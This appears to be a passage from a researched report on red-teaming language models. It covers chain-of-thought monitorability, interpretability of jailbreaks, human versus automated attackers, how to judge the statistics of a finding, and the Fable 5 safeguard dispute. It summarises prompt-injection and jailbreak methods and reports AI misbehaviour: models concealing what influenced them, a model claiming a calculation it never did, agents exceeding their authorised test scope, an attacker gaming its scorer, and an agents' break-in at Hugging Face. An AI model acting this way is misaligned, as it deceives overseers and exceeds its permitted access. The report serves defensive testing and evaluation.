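Young got higher figures from 12 models with published weights. They switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Scoring the same answers by another method raised the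 overall figure to 82.6%. Because the figures depend so much on the hints and the judge, none of them is a general rate of honesty.

The differences between types of hint are more useful to a tester. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. If this carries over to ordinary use, the chain of thought may be a particularly poor guide to how earlier turns influence an answer.

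Models also leave things out of their stated reasoning when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on standard benchmarks, such as a model changing its line of argument to support the same answer to contradictory questions. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

Hints mainly reveal one kind of failure, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two more. In the first, the model needs the extra computation that writing a chain allows, but the words don't reflect that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the chain and checking whether performance falls as expected. In the second, the chain's exact wording carries information that a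 reader can't see. If so, rewording the chain without changing its apparent meaning should make the model perform worse.

The reasoning of newer models can be harder to monitor. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Astra could also do many more tasks without a chain of thought, and had more control over what it wrote in one. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. But OpenAI also said that a chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Monitors can still detect that something is wrong from an incomplete chain of thought, even if the chain is poor evidence of the cause.

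### Checking an explanation inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internals can change a step they think the model takes and see whether the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

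They applied the same method to a disguised request for dangerous information. The model named the dangerous subject straight away and began to comply, then broke off and refused. The trace suggested that the model had produced the name without connecting it to a request for instructions, so the steps that normally lead to a refusal had barely started. Someone reading only the reply would naturally think that the model had understood the request from the start. When the researchers activated the missing connection, the model could refuse immediately. Activating its more general response to the subject never made a refusal the most likely outcome. This supports their explanation over the simpler one that the model had failed to detect the subject.

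Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a different disguise, where the model recognized the request and refused it. A trace of the model's internals suggested that the refusal hardly depended on what the user wanted to do, and when the researchers substituted a harmless question about safety, the model refused that too. Ordinary tests, without access to the internals, confirmed that the disguise made refusals more likely. The researchers had assumed that it weakened the model's resistance, but not by enough to work, and the original replies were consistent with that.

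In this case, checking an explanation led the researchers to a flaw they hadn't been looking for. This is only one preliminary example, but it supports the claim that a working model can help testers find flaws. The researchers still couldn't explain the refusal, because their trace ended in activity they couldn't interpret.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. Understanding the trace of even a short prompt can take hours. Testers outside the company can't use the method on a closed model, but they can apply similar methods to models with published weights.

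An explanation that passes such a test may hold only for the case tested. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore explain one jailbreak at a time. They take a request that a model refuses and a jailbreak version that succeeds, then copy small parts of the model's internal state from the refused version into the successful one until the model refuses again. On a Llama chat model this took six changes on average, while earlier methods generally failed even after 20. The small number of changes makes the result informative, since copying enough of the refused version would presumably restore the refusal anyway.

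Kumar and Ahuja doubt that one explanation fits all jailbreaks. In a study they cite, the model internally represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks but answered anyway. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, apparently hadn't yet recognised what the user was asking for. Two jailbreaks can look the same in a transcript but have different causes, so a tester who has explained one can't assume the next will respond to the same changes.

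### Reading human motives into the model

Testers often describe LLMs with metaphors. In the interviews by Inie and colleagues, the most common was a fortress with walls to get around. Others were a vehicle to steer and a captive to command. Inie and colleagues warn that metaphors can influence people's reasoning without their noticing. For example, a tester who pictures a fortress might expect a prompt that gets past the model once to keep working, because a hole in a wall stays open until someone repairs it. The same prompt may fail on the next nine tries.

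Testers can use psychological language to predict what a model will do, even if the model doesn't feel any pressure to do it. Inie and colleagues cite an automated tool built on persuasion techniques from the social sciences, which outperformed algorithm-focused jailbreak methods. This would make sense if LLMs have learned from a great deal of writing in which people respond to persuasion.

"Motivated reasoning" is another useful term. Anthropic asked Claude for a cosine it couldn't easily calculate and suggested an answer, and Claude sometimes worked backwards from that answer to find steps that led to it. A tester who knows the term can predict that a different suggestion will produce different steps, and then check.

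When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, Claude claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the network. The trace suggests that it only guessed. A tester who called this a lie would be implying that Claude knew how it had really got the answer and might admit it under questioning. Anthropic instead uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshitting", which means that the speaker doesn't care whether a statement is true. That fits the evidence better, although it still describes the model in human terms.

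Researchers can slip into the same habit. Young searched for keywords and found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, against 28.6% of the final answers, and concluded that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgment. But the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a model that replied with little more than a letter would have left the hint out too. Asking for a full explanation in the final answer would help to distinguish concealment from brevity. If the hint then appeared, there would be much less reason to suspect concealment.

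### Fixing a flaw without explaining it

Developers can reduce failures without knowing their cause. When OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection against Atlas, OpenAI trained the browser agent on the attacks it was failing to resist. All Atlas users had the retrained agent by December 2025. OpenAI could also see from the attack records where to improve its monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. It compares prompt injection to scams and doesn't expect such repairs to eliminate it completely.

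However, a wrong explanation can lead to a bad repair. Davies and Bearman warn about training that penalises particular content in the chain of thought. The model may misbehave as before but stop writing about it, which deprives testers of a warning sign.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may have made the opposite mistake when it refused the harmless safety question. Anthropic's researchers speculate that the disguise resembled attacks the model had learned to refuse in training, though they found no direct evidence. If they are right, further training only on disguised attacks could make the problem worse. A developer who suspected this would also train the model on harmless requests in the same disguise.

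Internal explanations may eventually allow more precise repairs, but Kumar and Ahuja already had both the jailbreak and the plain request behind it, and their six changes were specific to that jailbreak. A developer has to protect the model against prompts nobody has written yet.

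## Do people or machines find more flaws, and do they find the same ones?

Three studies have had people and programs attack the same targets. Automation did better in the earliest, people did better in the next, and an automated attacker did much better in the most recent. Each study measured success differently and gave people and programs different amounts of time, information and practice.

### Scripts and persistence on Crucible

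Crucible is a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. The security company Dreadnode built it and sets the challenges, which mostly involve getting a secret string, called a flag, out of an LLM application. Users can type into a chat window or connect their own program, and Dreadnode supplies sample code. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

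The study's main unit of analysis is the user-challenge pair, which covers all of one person's messages on one challenge. Users succeeded in 69.5% of the pairs where they automated at least some of the work, and in 47.6% of those they did entirely by hand. Only 347 pairs, about 5%, involved any automation. Success per attempt was much lower for everyone, at just under 2%.

The users didn't report which method they used, so the researchers had to infer it. They labelled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They used a trained classifier and two LLM judges to help label the less obvious cases. The judges often disagreed, with one flagging 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

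These rules mix up automation with persistence. A user who loses interest after five messages counts as a manual failure, while someone who typed 1,001 messages by hand would count as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the study can't separate the benefit of using a program from the benefit of making more attempts. Users also chose their own method, and people who can write an attack script may be better at attacking models in other ways too.

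The users who automated their attempts don't seem to have picked easier challenges, so the choice of challenges probably doesn't explain the gap. Applying the paper's manual success rate for each challenge to the mix they attempted gives roughly 48%, almost the same as the manual average. However, they did worse than people working by hand on five of the 30 challenges. On two others, nobody succeeded by hand, although few people tried. Many of these comparisons rest on a handful of automated attempts.

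Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. The paper calls this 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of the two medians is nearly eight. As Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, users have no reason to write a script for a challenge they have just solved by hand, so nearly all the easiest wins count as manual. The clock also ran from a user's first message to the successful one, including any breaks, so a user who began by hand and then stopped to write a program would look slow.

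Two of the paper's examples show the difference in style. One automated session got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th attempt. In another challenge, a person got the flag with their twelfth message, which presented the request as a game. Few people would have made 614 attempts, but the example doesn't show that a person who did would have failed.

### A fixed test, a search and a crowd

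*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most were originally reported to let almost no attacks through, but when the researchers used attackers that could adapt to each defence, most failed more than 90% of the time. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, including the contest organiser HackAPrompt.

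For prompt injection, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does a job for a user in a simulated workplace and reads some text that an attacker controls. Each scenario pairs a user's job with an attacker's goal, such as sending an email the user didn't ask for. They used the benchmark's stock attack as the fixed test and compared it with an automated search that had up to 800 attempts per scenario. The search kept a pool of promising attacks, which an LLM rewrote based on the target's responses.

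The percentages below are shares of scenarios, from a set of 80.

| Target | Fixed test | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injections | 5% | 96% |
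| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defence | 35% | 100% |

An owner who ran only the fixed test would have thought GPT-5 Mini was immune. For every pairing of model and defence, at least half of the successful adaptive searches needed no more than 110 attempts. Whether the program adapts therefore matters a great deal when choosing between kinds of automation. On most of these targets, replacing the fixed test with the adaptive search made a bigger difference than replacing the search with people did in the comparison that followed.

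To collect attacks from people, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed an attack, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, so contestants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

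The contest and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each with a particular model and defence. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

Those two figures aren't directly comparable. A scenario counted as broken if any contestant succeeded, and each scenario attracted many contestants, though usually fewer than 500, while the search ran only once. If five people each break a different two of ten scenarios, they have broken all ten together, but only 20% individually. A pooled score depends heavily on how much the contestants differ, and several hundred strangers have a wide range of habits and knowledge. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would also improve the search a lot, because its results varied widely between runs.

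Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, or about 22, two more than the search. The other two broke fewer than the search. Individual people and the search therefore performed similarly, but three people are too few to show what a typical expert would achieve.

Whether to pool results depends on the purpose of the comparison. An owner who wants to know if an agent can withstand attacks from the public needs the pooled figure, since one successful attacker is enough to do harm. An owner choosing between hiring one tester and running one search would learn more from the individual results.

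Success per attempt is even harder to interpret in an open contest, because people choose where to put their effort. In one pair of challenges, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with one. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The people who took on the filtered challenge were probably more skilled or had more practice. Large contests also produce many failed attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a month-long contest in which 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models produced over 60,000 successful policy violations, a success rate of about 3%.

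### GPT-Red against contestants

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a contest that Gray Swan held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as marking an email about an urgent deadline as read, and then give the user no sign in its final reply that anything had gone wrong. Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

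In OpenAI's copy, the target was GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

The contestants had some help that real attackers would lack. They could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause. They could also try an attack and read the agent's response before submitting it for judging. However, the site hid the models' names, so nobody could deliberately specialise in GPT-5.1. That model joined only in the second wave and received fewer attempts than the others. Contestants also varied in skill and commitment, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity.

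It isn't clear what the 13% measures. In the original contest, contestants taken together broke GPT-5.1 in a larger share of the scenarios. For a later benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. The benchmark includes 109 attacks that had worked on GPT-5.1, so contestants must have broken it in at least 13 scenarios, or 35% of the 37 in the two main waves. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its copy used different scenarios or stricter scoring, or because the figure is an average over people or attempts. The company's announcement doesn't give the number of either.

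Another of OpenAI's results makes it seem more likely that the human figure is an average. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training and with one attack per scenario, roughly matched that figure. This would be very surprising if the figure measured the combined efforts of a large crowd, but much less so if it measured a typical contestant or submission. GPT-5.5 did better when it could test its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries, so its training contributed something beyond extra attempts.

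That training also gave GPT-Red relevant practice, because OpenAI trained it against a group of OpenAI models that are likely to share some weaknesses with GPT-5.1. The contest's scenarios and goals were new to GPT-Red, but OpenAI already knew that fake chain-of-thought attacks nearly always worked on the target. GPT-Red also received more detailed feedback than a person gets on a contest website.

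The trial is good evidence that an automated attacker can break most of a set of unfamiliar scenarios on a recent model, but much weaker evidence of how much better it does than people. A fairer test would have GPT-Red attack another company's model and give a group of experienced testers the same feedback and a stated budget.

### Why the verdicts differ

In each case, the side with more effort behind it won. On Crucible, automated sessions beat manual ones with almost 60 times as many attempts. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, a crowd beat a single run of a search. GPT-Red, which had a training run on the scale of those for OpenAI's leading models, beat contestants working in their spare time. Effort fits these results better than the great improvement in automated attackers between 2024 and 2026 does, because automation was already ahead in the oldest study.

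In the second study, people beat the search mostly because their results were pooled. The difference almost disappears when the search is compared with individuals. In the third, the choice of target matters most, because one side had practised on related models. On Crucible, users chose how to work and when to give up, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

Some of these results apply better than others to a test commissioned in December 2026. Crucible's data stop in March 2025, and Dreadnode had already had to replace some of the models behind its challenges as providers retired them. The GPT-Red trial is more recent, but OpenAI doesn't let anyone else use GPT-Red. An owner who uses a general-purpose LLM as an attacker and limits it to a few hundred attempts is in a situation more like that of Nasr and colleagues. Their search did about as well as one good contestant, so a similar search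 would be useful to a small team but wouldn't adequately replace a crowd.

### Different routes or different flaws

A method that finds more flaws may still miss some that the other would catch. The contests provide little evidence about this, because their organisers chose the flaws in advance. People and programs were all trying to extract the same flag or trigger the same action, and could differ only in how they did it. A contestant who noticed an unrelated fault would have earned nothing for it, although advocates of exploratory testing consider such discoveries one of its main benefits.

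People and programs seem to find some of the same attack strategies. Dziemian and colleagues used LLMs to sort the contestants' attacks into 27 strategies. The fake chain of thought had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of attempts, and an early version of GPT-Red also found it. Nasr and colleagues looked briefly through the attacks from their automated search and noticed no completely new strategies.

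OpenAI's automated attacker for the Atlas browser, by contrast, found strategies that the company's human testers had missed. In one OpenAI demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email got it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI says most earlier automated attackers produced simpler failures, such as getting a model to output a set phrase or take one unintended action. But OpenAI doesn't report what the human testers found that the program missed, so readers can't tell whether the program had become better than the testers at finding flaws or just found different ones.

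The flaws people find also depend on who takes part. In Gray Swan's contest, one contestant supplied all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical successes. Between them, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that contestant, the crowd would have looked considerably less inventive.

Mulla and colleagues suggest that automation is better at systematic exploration and people are better at problems that need a creative leap. Their success rates offer some support for this, but their timings are evidence against it. People were faster by a median of 13 minutes on the systematic challenges, while automation was faster by 12 minutes on challenges where the LLM was connected to other software.

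The most direct comparison of findings comes from ordinary software. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for a penetration test and matched them in pairs by experience. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a computer network and could report any flaw they found. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an LLM-based coding agent, and the other could not use an LLM. The study bears on the testing of LLMs only by analogy, because the targets were applications and servers and the comparison was between people with an LLM and people without one.

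As a group, the testers with an LLM found 104 distinct flaws, and those without one found 62. Both groups found 46 of the same flaws. Of the 16 that only the unaided testers found, the researchers rated ten as high severity and one as critical. The researchers also let the agent work alone for the same length of time, and it found 22 flaws. The study found 128 flaws in total, so eight of the agent's findings were on neither group's list.

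Chance could account for some of these differences. Two groups of 20 people using the same method would also produce different lists, and the study doesn't measure how different they would be. The median unaided tester found only two flaws, and only three unaided testers found anything on the internal network behind the publicly accessible servers. A few strong testers may therefore have made most of the group's unique findings. The highest score in the study also belonged to someone without an LLM.

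The routes testers took into the internal network are better evidence of a real difference. Thirteen testers with an LLM got in, 12 of them through the same weak application. Two of the unaided testers got in through the network's gateway instead. Nobody with an LLM managed this, and only one agent tried, because its user explicitly suggested it. Sharing an LLM may have made the testers' approaches more alike, even as it helped them find more. If the same is true of tests on LLMs, a team that relies on one automated attacker would lose some of the variety that makes a crowd effective.

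Researchers could test this on LLMs by giving people and automated attackers the same open-ended brief and budget. Reviewers who didn't know where each finding came from could then merge the duplicates. Using at least two groups for each method could also show how much the lists would have differed by chance.

### Combining people and machines

Many researchers and companies recommend using both people and programs. They usually suggest that a person find a flaw, a program repeat it and try variations, and a person judge the results. OpenAI uses manual, automated and mixed methods, and it plans to keep using human testers and outside firms alongside GPT-Red. For Atlas, it can also feed techniques it sees real attackers using into its automated process, which imitates them and helps improve the defences.

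Dziemian and colleagues used a similar division of labour after their contest. They reran 2,679 of the contestants' successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Individual contestants could hardly have discovered this pattern, and the researchers needed the contestants' attacks to find it. The pattern gives testers a reason to save any attack that beats their most resistant model and try it on the rest.

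People also have to check the scoring. Nasr and colleagues trained automated attackers, one of which learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This revealed nothing useful about the defence, so the researchers verified all of their attacks by hand. In their contest, the automatic scorer was sometimes wrong, and human judges had to settle the contestants' appeals.

The Crucible results are harder to reconcile with the usual advice to combine human creativity with automation, which Mulla and colleagues also give. Users who relied entirely on automation solved the challenge in 76.9% of 160 user-challenge pairs, while those who mixed manual and automated sessions on the same challenge solved it in 63.1% of 187. Both groups did better than users who worked only by hand.

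One plausible explanation is that many of the mixed pairs began with a failure. A user who got stuck on a challenge by hand and then wrote a script would count as mixed, whereas one who succeeded by hand would never need the script. The mixed group would then contain more of the cases that had already proved difficult. Users who started with a script may also have been more experienced, or manual work may have used up time that would have been better spent on automation. The order of each user's sessions would help to distinguish these explanations, and a trial that assigned the methods at random would do so more reliably. "Mixed" on Crucible meant any combination of manual and automated work, which may have had little in common with the careful division of labour that the Crucible paper recommends.

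The study of penetration testers by Yu and colleagues is better evidence that people can improve on a machine working alone, though it too covers ordinary networks. The lone agent found 22 flaws, compared with an average of 15.3 for testers with an LLM, but it never reached the internal network. It kept working on an application that led no further. One tester whose agent had stalled on the same application directed it to a different one, and the agent got through. When a second tester's agent reported that it had run out of options, the tester asked it to search more widely, and it found a way in. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

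Those people contributed mainly by deciding where to look next. In nearly half of the 1,131 interventions that the researchers recorded, they told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth they restricted or stopped it. The agent did most of the technical work, and the person's main job was to notice when it was stuck. This differs from the usual advice, which is for a person to make the discovery and leave the repetition to a machine.

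Human supervision was much less effective at keeping the agents within the agreed scope. Fifteen of the 20 testers with an LLM strayed into systems they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without one. In one case, an agent listed a forbidden network among its suggestions, the tester selected it, and the agent treated that choice as authorisation. Yu and colleagues recommend technical limits on which systems an agent can reach, because a single instruction can trigger more actions than a person can monitor.

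The extra findings also made more work for reviewers, who had to examine 411 reported flaws from the testers with an LLM and 139 from those without. They rejected 25.5% of the flaws reported with an LLM and about 19% of the others. One kind of error they rejected or corrected was attributing stolen login details to the wrong machine, which could have led the owner to repair a system that wasn't at fault.

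## What a finding or a clean result proves

A reported flaw in an LLM is harder to check than a bug in ordinary software, because the same prompt may get a different reply next time. From a single bad reply, a tester can't tell whether the flaw would turn up in every conversation or one in ten thousand. The owner learns even less from a single failed attack, since the same attack might work on the next try.

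### Repeated tries

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1.97%, roughly the average on Crucible, that chance is 18% after ten attempts, about 50% after 35, and 99% after 232. A tester who gives up after 35 failures has therefore seen a result that a system with this weakness would produce about half the time.

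The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. This is roughly true when a program sends the same prompt to the same configuration in new conversations, but rarely true in a real attack. People learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, or they keep rewording an idea that was never going to work. Prompts also differ in how often they work. If two prompts in a hundred always work and the rest never do, the average success rate is 2%, but someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 35 times still has only a 2% chance of success.

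The formula can be far off, as the automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran against GPT-5 Mini shows. The search broke 60 of 80 scenarios, half of them within 58 attempts. If every attempt in every scenario had been equally likely to succeed, that early pace would have broken practically all 80 by the limit of 800 attempts. The search failed in the other 20, so some scenarios were much harder than others, or the search got stuck in some of them.

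### When no attack succeeds

A model can still have a flaw when none of *n* trials succeeds. The usual upper 95% confidence bound on the success rate *p* is the highest rate that would produce no successes at least 5% of the time. It is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the answer is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a success, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

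In the challenge where 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an assistant all failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.05%, or one in 2,000. At that rate, about five of every 10,000 hostile emails the assistant read would succeed.

The bound covers only the kind of input that the tester sampled. GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's stock attack in all 80 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 3.75% on that attack's success rate, but the adaptive search then broke 75% of the scenarios. The trials also have to be independent. At the lowest temperature setting, a prompt sent 300 times may produce nearly the same reply each time, so the tester learns little more than from sending it once.

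A published success rate of 0.0% may not mean that every attempt failed. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the results list a 0.0% success rate for GPT-5 on a travel task, although the paper reports that contestants beat every challenge. Both can be true if there were a few successes among a great many submissions and the rate was rounded down to 0.0%.

### Who decides what counts

These calculations require someone to tell a success from a failure. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts, and many of them had difficulty telling the two apart. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews reflect academic research better than commercial testing.

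Some replies that the participants had to score began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Others responded to a dangerous request with instructions that were wrong or invented, and participants found it hard to decide whether a model fails by engaging with such a request or only by giving accurate help. Two participants weren't sure whether supplying the lyrics of a pop song broke copyright law. Another, who worked abroad, struggled to score prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home.

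Most participants had too many replies to read, so they used programs to score them. One had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats. A participant who compared several scoring programs found that searching for harmful words led to false alarms and misses, and that an LLM judge could give the same prompt different scores on different runs. Another complained that researchers rarely check how good a judge is before relying on it.

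Participants generally trusted people more, but only eight reported using any human evaluation, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the evaluators. The study doesn't measure how often people and LLM judges disagree. Human scores aren't fully reliable either, since agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and its reviewers was poor.

A judge's mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a scanner collects 10,000 replies and ten are harmful. The judge catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which adds about 100 false alarms. Only about one in twelve flagged replies is a real failure. A person can read the 109 flagged replies in an afternoon and throw out the false alarms, but will probably never see the harmful reply that the judge missed.

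A clean result is also weaker if the judge misses failures. If the judge detects only half the failures, the rule-of-three bound doubles, so 300 clean trials put the failure rate below 2% instead of 1%. The tester can estimate the miss rate by having people score a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, or by giving the judge replies that people have already scored.

Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the scoring. Nasr and colleagues found one repeating a string when it attacked StruQ, a defence meant to stop injected text from changing a model's answer. The attacker's score depended on how likely the target was to produce a particular phrase, and it could choose both the phrase and the text around it. Repetition raised the score because language models tend to continue a repeated string. Nasr and colleagues recommend using scoring rules that stay close to real-world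 success and looking at the attacks as well as the scores.

Even when a scorer works perfectly, the same submissions can produce different success rates depending on how success is defined. On the contest website, an attack counted as a success only if the agent completed both the user's job and the attacker's. When the researchers compared people with the automated search, they counted every attack that achieved the attacker's goal, whether or not the agent also completed the user's job.

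### The dispute over Claude Fable

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a disagreement over whether a finding was a serious flaw. It had released them on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of trusted partners and released Fable to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking.

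Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and describes the report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers had given the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

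Amazon took the report to the government on June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Axios' sources said the jailbreak had reached capabilities that threatened national security. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos, reports the administration's account, which David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, posted on social media. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. There is also a technical reason to take the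 finding seriously. Kahn (2026) points out in *Fix this code* that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

Moussouris thought there was no flaw to fix. She told The Atlantic that the behaviour was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Defenders need a model that can repair bugs and write tests for the repairs, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, saying that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the reported behaviour (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

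Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow, meaning it unlocked a specific behaviour, whereas a universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

All of these parties had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and Moussouris's firm helps companies manage vulnerabilities, although she said Anthropic wasn't paying her. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models.

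Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris's account doesn't mention this. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. The company called the finding a borderline case. It had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and in its view the jailbreak had only got past the classifiers within that margin.

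The exploit code makes it harder to call everything in the report intended behaviour. After the dispute, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's classifiers are meant to do. It counts fixing simple or known vulnerabilities as benign, but the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Amazon's researchers had therefore found a real gap in the safeguards. If Anthropic's comparison is right, though, the gap gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models. One side was largely addressing whether the safeguard had failed, and the other how much harm the failure could do.

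Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Moussouris had predicted that no fix would be meaningful and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about this technique, but the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

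### Rating severity

Anthropic proposes to address such disputes with a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a provisional level from 0 to 4. Assessors can raise the level if they think the scores understate the risk, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, however easy it is to use.

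The severity rating can therefore change while the model's behaviour stays the same, so it needs a date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The scale also measures each model against the other tools available, so a dangerous ability that every leading model shares could score 0 in all of them. This weakness benefits the companies drafting the scale. Anthropic had just used the same comparison to argue that the Amazon finding was minor.

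### A report that someone else can check

Outsiders had to judge the Amazon finding from summaries by people with a stake in it. An exercise at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2024 tried to set a better standard for reporting flaws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the exercise with the 2023 event, where participants looked for one-off prompts that would provoke several models (CSET, 2024).

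In 2024, all participants tested one model and compared its behaviour with its model card, a document describing how the model and its safeguards should work. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the card. Because the model's replies vary at random, participants also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. They used Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute that could run the same prompt many times. A team of judges spent the whole weekend evaluating every report by hand.

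The model card gave participants and judges a basis for their arguments, which the parties to the Fable dispute lacked when the dispute began. But a card can be incomplete, and a harmful reply it doesn't cover might not count as a flaw. CSET also warns that a testing framework can't establish which kinds of failure matter.

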